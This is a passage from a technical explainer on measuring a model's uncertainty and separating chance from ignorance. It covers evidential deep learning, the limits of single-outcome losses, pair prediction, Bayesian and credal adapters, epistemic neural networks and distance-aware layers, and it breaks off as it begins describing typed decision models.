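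*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, given an X-ray, outputs a 50% probability that the bone will need a cast. The scan may be ambiguous to everyone, or it may clearly show one of two conditions that the model has not learned to tell apart. A second opinion is much more useful when the scan is clear.

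### Distributions over probabilities

A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of one probability. For the fair coin, it would put all its weight on 0.5. For the unknown coin, it would spread its weight evenly from 0 to 1. The total uncertainty about a toss then splits into two parts. If *p* is the unknown probability of heads and *p̄* is its average under the distribution,

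$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \text{Var}(p)$$

The left side is the variance of one toss, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The first term on the right is the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned the bias, so it measures chance. The second term measures ignorance. For the fair coin, the split is 1/4 = 1/4 + 0. For the unknown coin, it is 1/4 = 1/6 + 1/12, so two-thirds of the uncertainty is still chance. For an X-ray of a patient who either certainly needs a cast or certainly does not, all of the 1/4 is ignorance.

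### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is the best-known attempt to make a network output such a distribution directly. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, kept an ordinary classifier and replaced only the softmax in its readout. The new readout gives each of the *K* classes a number *e_k* that cannot be negative, which they call the evidence for that class. Adding 1 to each number gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one:

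$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here *p̂_k* is the average probability of class *k*, and *u* is the reported ignorance, which falls from 1 towards 0 as total evidence grows. This readout can represent both coins. With no evidence for heads or tails, the Dirichlet is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so *p̂* is 0.5 and *u* is 1. With 499 units of evidence for each side, *p̂* is still 0.5, but *u* is 0.002.

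The word "evidence" suggests a count of relevant observations, but the network doesn't count anything. It computes *e_k* from the input as it would any other output, and what the number means depends on the training loss. For one example, with *y_k* equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss of Sensoy and colleagues is

$$\sum_k \left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda \, \text{KL}$$

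The first term is the squared error of the average probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as *S* grows, so minimizing it encourages more evidence. The KL term counteracts this by penalizing distance from the uniform distribution. Evidence for the correct class is removed first, so the penalty applies only to misleading evidence. The weight *λ* rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

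Sensoy and colleagues tested the design by rotating a handwritten "1". An ordinary network classified it as a 2, with high probability, at angles between about 60 and 100 degrees. The evidential network's reported uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. This is useful, but it doesn't show that *u* has the right value. The value also depends on the choice of loss. Sensoy and colleagues tried two versions based on log loss and found that they produced excessive evidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), an evaluation of binary classifiers, describes the method with one of those versions.

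### Why a single outcome cannot reward an honest report

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two minimal requirements for a loss of this kind, considering repeated, independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. First, the reported uncertainty should on average never rise as tosses accumulate, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited tosses, the report should converge on the true bias.

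Bengs and colleagues proved that the usual losses fail. Without a penalty term, the Brier score or log loss averaged over the reported distribution is always lowest when all the weight is on one value. After three heads in four tosses, the lowest-loss report is complete certainty that the bias is 0.75. A penalty for concentration fails in the same way if its weight *λ* is too small, and if *λ* is too large, the report does not converge on the truth. The proofs may leave a range of workable values in between, so they also ran simulations with the Brier score. The table shows the entropy of the lowest-loss report in bits, where 0 is complete certainty and 9.97 is an even spread.

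| Penalty weight *λ* | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | Coin with 5% heads, 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 4.87 | 4.85 |

Uncertainty falls with more tosses, as it should, except at the smallest weight. But its level depends on *λ* and hardly at all on the coin. After 100,000 tosses, exact Bayesian updating from a uniform prior would give about 2.7 bits for the fair coin and about 1.5 for the biased coin, whose bias is easier to estimate. A weight of 0.5 is therefore about right for the fair coin and 0.1 for the biased one, but choosing between these weights requires already knowing the bias.

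A cleverer loss might still have escaped the problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore asked whether any loss could reward a learner for reporting its actual belief. They assumed that the loss compares a reported distribution *R* with one observed outcome. If the learner's belief has an average probability of heads *p̄*, the expected loss is

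$$\bar p \, L(R, \text{heads}) + (1-\bar p)\, L(R, \text{tails})$$

This formula depends on the average of the belief but not on its spread. The fair coin and the unknown coin both have an average of 0.5, so any report has the same expected loss for both. Any report that is best for one coin is also best for the other, so no loss of this form can make the honest report the single best choice in both cases.

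Their theorem covers two kinds of loss. One kind falls whenever the report gives the observed outcome a higher average probability, and the other favours flatter reports. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are not exhaustive, but conclude that there "seems to be" no strictly proper loss for second-order reports, meaning one for which the honest report is the only optimum. The two-coin argument is enough to establish this. It does not rule out weaker losses, such as a Brier score applied only to the average, under which no report scores better than an honest one. But every other report with the same average scores equally well, so the loss does not reward getting the spread right.

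The result has limits that matter when choosing a design. It doesn't affect ordinary probabilities, which proper scoring rules reward correctly. Evidential networks may still be useful for flagging strange inputs, but their loss doesn't guarantee what the flag measures. The result also doesn't rule out methods that get their spread from something other than the loss, such as Bayesian weights or ensembles of networks. Bengs and colleagues think that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, and that the prior influences the answer. However, their argument assumes that the loss scores one outcome at a time.

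### Two tosses of the same coin

Suppose that the forecaster must predict two tosses of the same coin together. The fair coin gives two heads with probability 1/4. For the unknown coin, the probability is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^2 \, d\theta = \frac{1}{3}$$

The difference, 1/12, is the variance of the bias, which measured ignorance earlier. For any distribution over *θ*, the probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of heads on one toss is E[*θ*²] − E[*θ*]², which is the definition of the variance. No special second-order loss is needed, because an ordinary log loss on the four possible pairs of results rewards the forecaster for reporting a probability of two heads of 1/4 for the first coin and 1/3 for the second.

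Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. They compare the model to a student who glances at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student didn't already know it. The model learns to predict two independent answers to the same question, and sees the first while predicting the second. Its ignorance about an answer *y* is then

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\bigr]$$

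where *p*(*y* | *y*) is the probability of *y* as the second answer when *y* was also the first. For the unknown coin, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, so *V* is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12. For the fair coin, the first toss changes nothing and *V* is zero. Johnson and colleagues proved that calibrated predictions of pairs are equivalent to second-order calibration, in which both the average and the variance of the true probabilities are correct.

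Bengs and colleagues stress that a learner's epistemic uncertainty has no true value. Johnson and colleagues give it one by redefining ignorance as how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the model treats alike. The unknown coin is now drawn from a bag of differently biased coins that look the same to the model. Researchers can check a claim about the bag by counting. But the guarantee holds only on average over inputs like those in the data, so it offers little assurance about an individual case or a new kind of input.

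To test the method, Johnson and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's reported variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities; the two should match.

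| Method | Reported, standard task | Actual, standard task | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, treating all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

Only pair prediction came close on both tasks. The ensemble's reported variance stayed the same while its actual error nearly tripled. Evidential deep learning was furthest off on the standard task, and the ordinary network was furthest off on the harder one. The evidential network's ordinary probabilities were also poor, so its large errors partly come from a bad fit to the data.

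Johnson and colleagues also trained a small transformer to make statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Many different statements about a digit are true, so any one of them has a low probability even when the model has learned the digit. The researchers therefore used the ratio *p*(*y*) / *p*(*y* | *y*) as a confidence score. For a digit the model had not learned, the statement that it was spelled "seven" had a probability of 0.2%, which rose to 2.4% when the same statement was given as the first answer. The ratio of 0.09 clearly indicated that the model did not know the digit.

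For a calibrated model, the average rate of false statements is at most one minus the average score, and the results roughly followed this rule. The false-statement rate was similar or lower when answers were filtered by this score instead of by token probability or agreement among samples. However, calibration over pairs of whole sentences is difficult. Some scores exceeded 1, which a calibrated model would never produce, and a few malformed answers scored 10,000 or more.

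The ratio also solves the problem of synonyms from the previous section. Suppose one model is split evenly between two wordings of "Paris", matching how people answer, and another is split evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon" when only one is correct. Both models give each of their two answers a probability of 0.5. Showing the first model one answer doesn't help it predict the next, so its score is 1. Showing the second model one answer makes it certain that the next will be the same, so its score is 0.5.

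### What repeated outcomes cost

Two labels per input are enough to estimate the variance, but not the full distribution over probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the method to any number of labels, *k*. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if its predicted mixture of probabilities matches the true mixture among the inputs that receive the same prediction. The error from having finitely many labels per input shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

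Their method can also work on a finished model. It groups inputs by the model's ordinary prediction, collects several labels for each input in a calibration set, and records how the labels are distributed within each group. In the X-ray example, two doctors would disagree half the time about ambiguous scans but always agree about clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained with one label per picture, using half of CIFAR-10H for calibration. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as they used more labels, and using more than two gave a significant gain.

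The number of labelled inputs needed can grow quickly with the number of possible labels. Under their formula, estimating the distribution of label pairs in a group to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, requires about 1,000 pairs for two possible labels and about 8,200 for ten. Extra pairs do not reduce the separate error from having only two labels per input. These figures are conservative, and the experiment used far fewer pairs. But the general bound grows as the number of possible labels raised to the power *k*, which rules out treating every possible paragraph as a label.

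Some outcomes happen only once, such as a patient's recovery or the result of an election. A second doctor's opinion measures disagreement among doctors, not the chance of recovery. The answers must also be independent. If two web pages copy the same source, their agreement will make the method overestimate the model's ignorance. The method measures how well a model matches the people or process that supplied its answers, so if those people share a misconception, a model that repeats it can get a perfect score.

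### Structure or training signal

A softmax over single labels cannot represent a second-order estimate, but the change needed is small. For images, Johnson and colleagues used a readout with one score for each pair of labels. For text, they used a transformer with the usual loss and placed two answers after each question. Evidential deep learning changes the readout in a similar way but lacks a training signal that would give the new numbers a definite meaning.

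The image experiment comes close to a controlled test of this point. The ordinary network and the basic pair predictor had the same type of backbone and learned from the same labels, but the ordinary network treated the two labels for each picture as separate examples, while the pair predictor learned them together. Accuracy was almost the same, at 93.9% and 93.6%, but the error in the reported variance fell from 0.076 with the ordinary network to 0.018 with the pair predictor. A backbone designed to preserve distances between inputs reduced the error further, to 0.009, a smaller gain than the one from learning the labels in pairs.

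Other designs are meant to work without repeated outcomes. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on top of one frozen language model. The smallest and largest probabilities that any adapter gives an answer become its lower and upper probabilities. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. When the researchers corrupted the supporting text, the commitment rate fell from between 87% and 92% to between 65% and 71%.

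These are good results for a modest change to an existing transformer. But the width of the range depends on how the researchers varied the adapters' training, and adding adapters can only widen it. The choice of adapters therefore acts like *λ* in Bengs and colleagues' simulations, and the range needs checking against real outcomes.

For many uses, the problem is smaller than in the coin example. If a question has one settled answer and the model chooses from a fixed list, a second independent answer would always match the first. Chance then contributes nothing, and the variance formula reduces to *p*(1 − *p*), so the ordinary probability already measures the model's ignorance. This is true of a question about a historical figure's birthplace and of many decisions companies want to automate. A second-order estimate is more useful when the question is vague or the outcome is random.

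## Network designs that measure what a model has not learned

Bengs and colleagues' results apply to networks trained to estimate their own lack of knowledge using a loss on single outcomes. Several designs avoid this problem by deriving the spread of their predictions from another source, such as differences between separately trained networks, a fixed random network, or the distance between a new input and the training data. Most of these designs can be added to an existing backbone, so the practical questions are what resources they require on a large language model and what their estimates can be used for.

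### Averaging over many networks

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well. Where data are plentiful, these networks make similar predictions. Where data are sparse they can disagree, which is a sign that the data did not settle the question. A Bayesian neural network therefore keeps a probability distribution over weights instead of a single trained setting. Given training data *D*, its prediction for an input *x* is an average over every possible set of weights *W*:

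$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with billions of weights, so practical methods average the predictions of a few sampled networks. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and treats them as the samples. Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, every run uses a slightly different network. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a variance for each weight and draws new weights for each run.

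With *M* sampled networks, the entropy of the average prediction *p̄* splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

The first part is the members' average uncertainty, which represents chance. The second is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, or how much the outcome would reveal about which member to believe. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses this second quantity to measure epistemic uncertainty.

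Suppose two members give a statement probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being true. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are disagreement. If both members give 0.5 instead, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the disagreement is zero. This is the entropy version of the variance split for the two coins.

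The split is unreliable when the members share a mistake and therefore agree on it, which can happen when networks are trained in the same way on the same data. Dropout may be worse, since *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that dropout can be a very poor approximation to the Bayesian average.

An ensemble also multiplies the cost of training and storage by its number of members. Few developers would train a leading language model ten times to get an uncertainty estimate, so most research on large models applies these ideas to a small part of the network.

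### Bayesian adapters

The usual small part is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a common tool for fine-tuning. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, *A* and *B* together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the number in the original matrix. A Bayesian adapter keeps a distribution over only these weights and leaves the transformer backbone unchanged.

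Besides cost, another reason to start with fine-tuning is that the benefit of Bayesian methods in pretraining is unclear, because the datasets are huge and the resulting models already seem fairly well calibrated (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model overconfident. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a small set of two-choice common-sense questions. Accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but the log loss got worse, rising from 1.66 to 2.61. Assigning 50% to each answer would have scored 0.69, so the fine-tuned model must have been extremely confident in many of its errors.

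Methods differ in how they get the distribution. Laplace-LoRA, the method introduced in the 2023 paper, fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a finished adapter, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each weight of *A* during fine-tuning. Training-free Bayesianization adds random noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that leaves its performance on a reference dataset almost unchanged. All three methods average predictions over the distribution, usually by sampling.

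*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions in calibration error of up to 84% on models with 7 billion to 30 billion parameters. The method added about 0.42 million parameters and used about a fifth more computing resources for fine-tuning.

Samplawski and colleagues benchmarked Bayesian adapters against temperature scaling, a simpler recalibration method that divides all of a model's scores by one number fitted on held-out data. On a standard multiple-choice dataset, with Qwen3 models of different sizes, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and training-free Bayesianization on every measure of uncertainty. They conclude that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

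One reason is that fine-tuning teaches models little on many of the usual test datasets. On one set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. A Bayesian adapter then has almost no new learning to be uncertain about, and acts as a computationally heavy form of recalibration. Bayesian methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared as the set grew.

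Samplawski and colleagues tested Bayesian methods on unfamiliar inputs, where they are supposed to be strongest, by adding increasing amounts of noise to medical scans and asking a vision-language model about them. Accuracy fell for every method. With ordinary adapters, the model's wrong answers still had high confidence, while most of the Bayesian adapters lowered it. Temperature scaling again did about as well as the Bayesian adapters, although it was fitted without any noisy scans.

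The clearest gain came when the model chose which examples to learn from next. It started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly picked ten more from a large pool. The Bayesian methods picked the examples with the most disagreement, and the others picked those with the highest total entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log loss than the non-Bayesian ones. The best was ScalaBL, which Samplawski and several of the same colleagues had designed. This fits the purpose of the entropy split, which is to separate examples where the members disagree, and a label would help, from those where they all agree that the outcome is random.

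The sampling methods ran the whole model ten times per question at the time of use. Laplace-LoRA avoided this but needed far more memory as models grew. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) tries to reduce the computing resources needed by using small draft models to estimate a large model's uncertainty, for example a 3-billion-parameter draft for an 8-billion-parameter target. The estimate then has to account for the differences between the drafts and the target as well as for what the target has not learned.

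Another obstacle is that every Bayesian or ensemble method surveyed in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) requires access to the model's internals. A company that uses a closed model through an interface can't add any of these methods itself.

### Sampling along a few directions

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, apply the Laplace idea to a whole network but vary its weights in only a few directions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights at once. Starting from a trained network, their method finds the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. It does this without ever writing out the full matrix of curvatures, which would be too large to store. Each direction *j* then gets a variance:

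$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

Here *λ_j* is the curvature, *σ*₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and *β* sets how much the data count relative to that assumption. The method draws random weights with these variances, runs the network once for each draw, and reports the spread of the outputs.

The main finding is about *β*, which grows in proportion to the number of training examples in standard Bayesian inference but which Edeling and Coveney keep fixed. Suppose *λ_j* and *σ*₀² are both 1 and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the standard rule sets *β* to 100,000. The variance along direction *j* is then 0.00001, so the sampled networks are almost identical in that direction. With *β* fixed at 100, the variance is about 0.01. The standard version has to add many flatter directions to get wide enough intervals, and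 large changes along these can distort the network's predictions.

The first test used a toy curve and a network with 2,701 weights. Edeling and Coveney added directions until the 90% intervals contained at least 90% of held-out values. With 50 training points, their version needed 2 directions and the standard one needed 31. With 1,000 points, they needed 2 and 43. In the second test, a network with about a million weights predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Three directions were enough for their version, while the standard one covered only about 60% of the values even with 50 directions.

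These error bars are useful and take little computation, but the test of their coverage is weak. The concrete experiment used the same data to choose the number of directions and to measure coverage, so good coverage was partly guaranteed. It is also doubtful that the spread measures what the network has not learned. On the toy curve, the intervals were essentially the same with 50 training points as with 1,000, although a network trained on twenty times as much data should have less left to learn. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that intervals from a standard Bayesian method are expected to shrink with more data, and that their method defines a different kind of distribution.

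The third test is the closest to generative AI. It used an LSTM, an older recurrent network, with about 1.6 million weights to write molecules as strings of characters. With the original weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings described valid molecules. Sampling weights along one, two and three directions reduced this to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435, respectively. Under the standard rule, the number of valid molecules and the rest of the output hardly changed. Edeling and Coveney were studying how sensitive the generator is to changes in its weights. They did not expect better probabilities, because the original network was already reasonably calibrated.

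They did not test the method on a transformer and left fine-tuned language models to future work. The science writer Roger Highfield, who has co-written with Coveney, fairly summarizes the advance as narrow but important in *How Science Works* (2026), and says that nobody has yet shown it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

### Epistemic neural networks

Osband and colleagues get a spread of predictions without sampling the weights of the main network. Their epistemic neural network takes a second input *z*, a random number or list of numbers called the epistemic index. A prediction that changes with *z* indicates something the network has not learned, while any uncertainty that remains when the prediction stays the same is due to chance.

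Their example is a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. One network gives each label a probability of 50% whatever the value of *z*, meaning that people would disagree about the drawing. Another predicts "rabbit" for half the values of *z* and "duck" for the other half, meaning that everyone would give the same label but the network hasn't learned which. Averaged over *z*, both networks give each label 50%.

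Asking each network for two labels of the same drawing distinguishes the networks, just as two tosses distinguished the coins. The first network gives "rabbit, rabbit" a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/2. If everyone sees a rabbit, the first network's log loss on the pair is 2 bits and the second's is 1 bit, although both have a loss of 1 bit on a single label. Osband and colleagues therefore judge networks by joint predictions, which cover several outcomes at once. They proved that a network with a small loss on single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, but that a small enough loss on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

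To turn an existing model into a network of this kind, they add an epinet, a small network that reads the model's internal features *φ*(*x*) along with *z*:

$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma_{\text{learned}}(\phi(x), z) + \sigma_{\text{prior}}(\phi(x), z)$$

The first term is the original model. The last is a fixed random network that adds a different disturbance for each *z*. Training with the ordinary log loss on single labels trains the learned part to cancel the disturbance on the training examples. On unfamiliar inputs, the cancellation is incomplete and the predictions vary with *z*.

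The epinet can learn something about ignorance from single outcomes because the right amount of spread comes from its random network rather than from the loss. The designer chooses the size of that spread in advance, which is the prior assumption that Bengs and colleagues consider unavoidable. Osband and colleagues proved that the procedure approaches the exact Bayesian answer for a simple linear model, but the evidence for large networks is experimental.

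In the main experiment, they froze a trained image classifier and added an epinet with one hidden layer of 50 units. On joint predictions, the combined model clearly beat an ensemble of 100 separately trained classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of those classifiers. The epinet also adds little compute, because the large model processes each input once and only the small network runs again for each value of *z*. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) later found a similar advantage on images that differed from the training data.

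The epinet made almost no difference on single predictions, however. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a benchmark in which most of the Bayesian methods were statistically indistinguishable from a well-tuned ordinary network on single predictions and differed only on joint ones. So an epinet is unlikely to help much when an operator only wants to accept or reject one answer. It is more useful for a series of related decisions, or for deciding what to learn.

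So far, researchers have used epistemic neural networks with language models mostly to choose training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a project that used one to choose fine-tuning examples and matched the usual performance with half the data. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the network represents uncertainty about a reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer. Developers can then ask people to rate the responses whose ratings would be most informative. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) combines this method with continual updating of the model and projects that the combination could reduce the human feedback needed by a factor of 1,000. The paper addresses uncertainty about human preferences, not about whether an answer is true, and leaves uncertainty in the language model itself to later research.

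### Distance from the training data

A different approach measures how far a new input is from anything in the training data. The best-known design is the spectral-normalised Gaussian process of Liu and colleagues (2020), which changes both parts of the network. The readout becomes a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from known examples. With a single training example, no noise and a standard choice of distance scale, the variance at distance *d* is

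$$1 - e^{-d^2}$$

This is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

These distances are between internal representations, so they are informative only if the backbone gives different inputs clearly different representations. An ordinary classifier may give a strange object almost the same representation as a familiar one, because nothing in its training discourages this. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which in networks with suitable connections also prevents different inputs from ending up with nearly the same representation. The backbone keeps its general structure but has to be trained under this limit, so the full design is harder to add to a finished language model than an epinet is. The full design needs only one pass through the network.

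The results from image classification are mixed. Osband and colleagues found that the epinet made substantially better joint predictions than this design. But a backbone that preserves distances improved the variance estimates of Johnson and colleagues' pair predictor. Preserving distances seems to work better alongside a good training signal than in place of one.

Similarity-Distance-Magnitude calibration applies the idea to language models without changing the backbone. Its author, Allen Schmaltz, argues that language models lack robust estimators of predictive uncertainty, and that existing methods fail mainly because they do not control epistemic uncertainty. In Schmaltz's view, an average over a test set gives too little information about an individual answer, especially when deployment data differ from the test data.

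*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) describes a new final layer that combines three signals. Similarity reflects how many of the nearest training examples the network classified correctly. Distance reflects how close the input is to the training set as a whole. Magnitude is the usual score *z_i* for each answer, which shows how far the input is from the boundary between answers. In outline, the layer changes softmax as follows:

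$$p_i = \frac{S^{\,D z_i}}{\sum_j S^{\,D z_j}}$$

*S* is larger when there are more good matches, and *D* falls towards 0 as the input gets further from the training data. Suppose two answers have scores of 2 and 0. Softmax gives the first a probability of 0.88 regardless of *S* and *D*. With *S* = 10 and *D* = 1, the new layer gives 0.99. With *S* = 2 and *D* = 0.1, it gives 0.53, close to an even split between the two answers.

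An operator can also look up the matching examples and check them, which a probability alone doesn't allow. *Reexpress*, an earlier paper on the approach, demonstrated it on fact-checking with the language model Mixtral 8x7B, using data unlike the training set, and on legal reasoning with GPT-4. It describes the resulting probabilities as robust to such differences in the data.

That is a strong claim, because distance is hard to interpret in language. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by one word, and both are close to many true statements about capitals. The method can tell them apart only if the backbone's representation separates true statements from false ones. The layer also needs labelled examples for the task. A convincing test would compare the method with temperature scaling, fitted on the same labels, on several kinds of shifted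 data.

### Keeping a set of models

Averaging an ensemble discards information. Five adapters that each favour a different answer can have the same average as five that each spread their probability across all the answers. The entropy split recovers part of this difference, but it gives a number that still needs a threshold. The credal language model of Manchingal and colleagues instead keeps each answer's range of probabilities across the adapters. If "Paris" ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 and "Lyon" from 0.1 to 0.3, the ranges don't overlap and the model answers "Paris". If the ranges are 0.35 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.5, they overlap and the model returns both answers.

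For open-ended questions, the system generates several likely answers, records the probability each adapter gives them, and uses the adapters to identify which answers mean the same thing. Some probability always remains on answers it didn't generate. The system adds all of this probability to the upper bound of every alternative, since all of it might belong to any one of them, which makes the rule more cautious.

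Manchingal and colleagues compared the scores of several designs on the same questions. The table shows AUROC for Gemma-2-9B on detecting the model's own errors and on detecting that someone had replaced the supporting text. CoQA has open-ended questions and OpenBookQA has multiple-choice ones.

| Score | CoQA, own errors | CoQA, replaced text | OpenBookQA, own errors | OpenBookQA, replaced text |
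|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.538 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.822 | 0.828 | 0.924 | 0.634 |
| Five adapters, total entropy | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.944 | 0.766 |
| Five adapters, disagreement | 0.723 | 0.854 | 0.941 | 0.767 |
| Credal lower probability | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.942 | 0.781 |

The base model was not fine-tuned on these datasets and the others were, so the gap between the first row and the rest overstates the value of measuring epistemic uncertainty. The fairest comparison for the credal score is with the total entropy of an ensemble that averages the same five adapters in the ordinary way. The credal score was 0.038 better than that entropy at detecting errors on CoQA and did no better on OpenBookQA. When the system answered only the 80% of CoQA questions that a score ranked as least uncertain, its accuracy was 85.0% with the credal score and 84.5%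 with the ensemble's entropy.

Disagreement was worse than total entropy at detecting errors on CoQA but better at detecting replaced text. The theory would suggest this result, because a model can be wrong for any reason, which makes total entropy the better guide to errors, while disagreement is a more specific sign that something about the input is unfamiliar. On one other dataset, however, total entropy was better at both.

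Part of the credal model's advantage comes from comparing meanings. On trivia questions without a supporting text, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.833, compared with 0.777 for the ensemble's entropy. When Manchingal and colleagues applied the credal rule only to the first token of the answer, the AUROC was 0.706.

The abstention results are more impressive. On CoQA, the three models tested answered between 31% and 48% of questions, and 91% to 96% of those answers were right. When the supporting text was replaced, they answered only 4% to 8%. But the rule can be far too cautious. The models answered at most 6% of trivia questions that came with a supporting passage, although their leading answer was right for 76% to 86% of them. The adapters had learned different formatting habits, such as whether to use capital letters, and the system counted much of this variation as uncertainty.

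Manchingal and colleagues stress that the rule has no threshold to tune. In practice, it made almost exactly the same choices as a rule that answers whenever the lower probability is at least 0.5. That is the right cut-off if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth. If a wrong answer costs *κ* times as much, the cut-off should be

$$\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

For an insurer whose errors cost four times what a correct decision earns, the threshold is 0.8. At that threshold, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16% of the CoQA questions, all correctly. The operator must therefore still choose the threshold, and a default that hides this choice could be expensive.

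The design keeps the transformer frozen, and each adapter takes about an hour to train on one graphics processor. Using it is slower than sampling from a single model. For a CoQA question, generating the answers took 7 to 12 seconds and comparing their meanings took another 5 to 12, while drawing 16 samples from a single model and measuring how far their meanings agreed took 2 to 3 seconds. Because the adapters share a backbone, measuring their disagreement can also miss errors they have in common. If the model learned a popular misconception in pretraining, all five adapters start from it and may well agree on the wrong answer, giving it a high lower probability.

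## How typed decision models return probabilities in place of text

Bayesian and credal adapters add an uncertainty estimate to a language model that still writes text. A typed decision model instead takes a list of permitted answers from the caller and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text.

TypeSafe released Jev, the model that made this interface popular, in September 2026. The company calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Almeida credits the model to "a new model architecture", a sampler that produces all answers in parallel, and a new training method. Imitations followed within days. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi and Saravia, 2026) cites a public leaderboard with about 150 open models of the same type. Many of their developers have published their designs, so it is possible to test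 how much the architecture contributes.

### One request from start to finish

A request to Jev contains a state and one or more questions. The state is the material to judge, such as a customer's message or a database record. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question. A choice picks one option from a list, a score rates the state on an ordered scale, and a "noul" asks whether a statement is true.

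Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, gives an example with invented probabilities. The state is a message from a customer whose payouts have failed three times, although the bank says everything is fine. The caller asks three questions about it:

| Question | Type | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this? | Choice | Payments 0.91, account 0.06, other 0.03 |
| Should it be escalated? | Noul | Yes 0.42 |
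| How urgent is it? | Score | Low 0.08, medium 0.20, high 0.72 |

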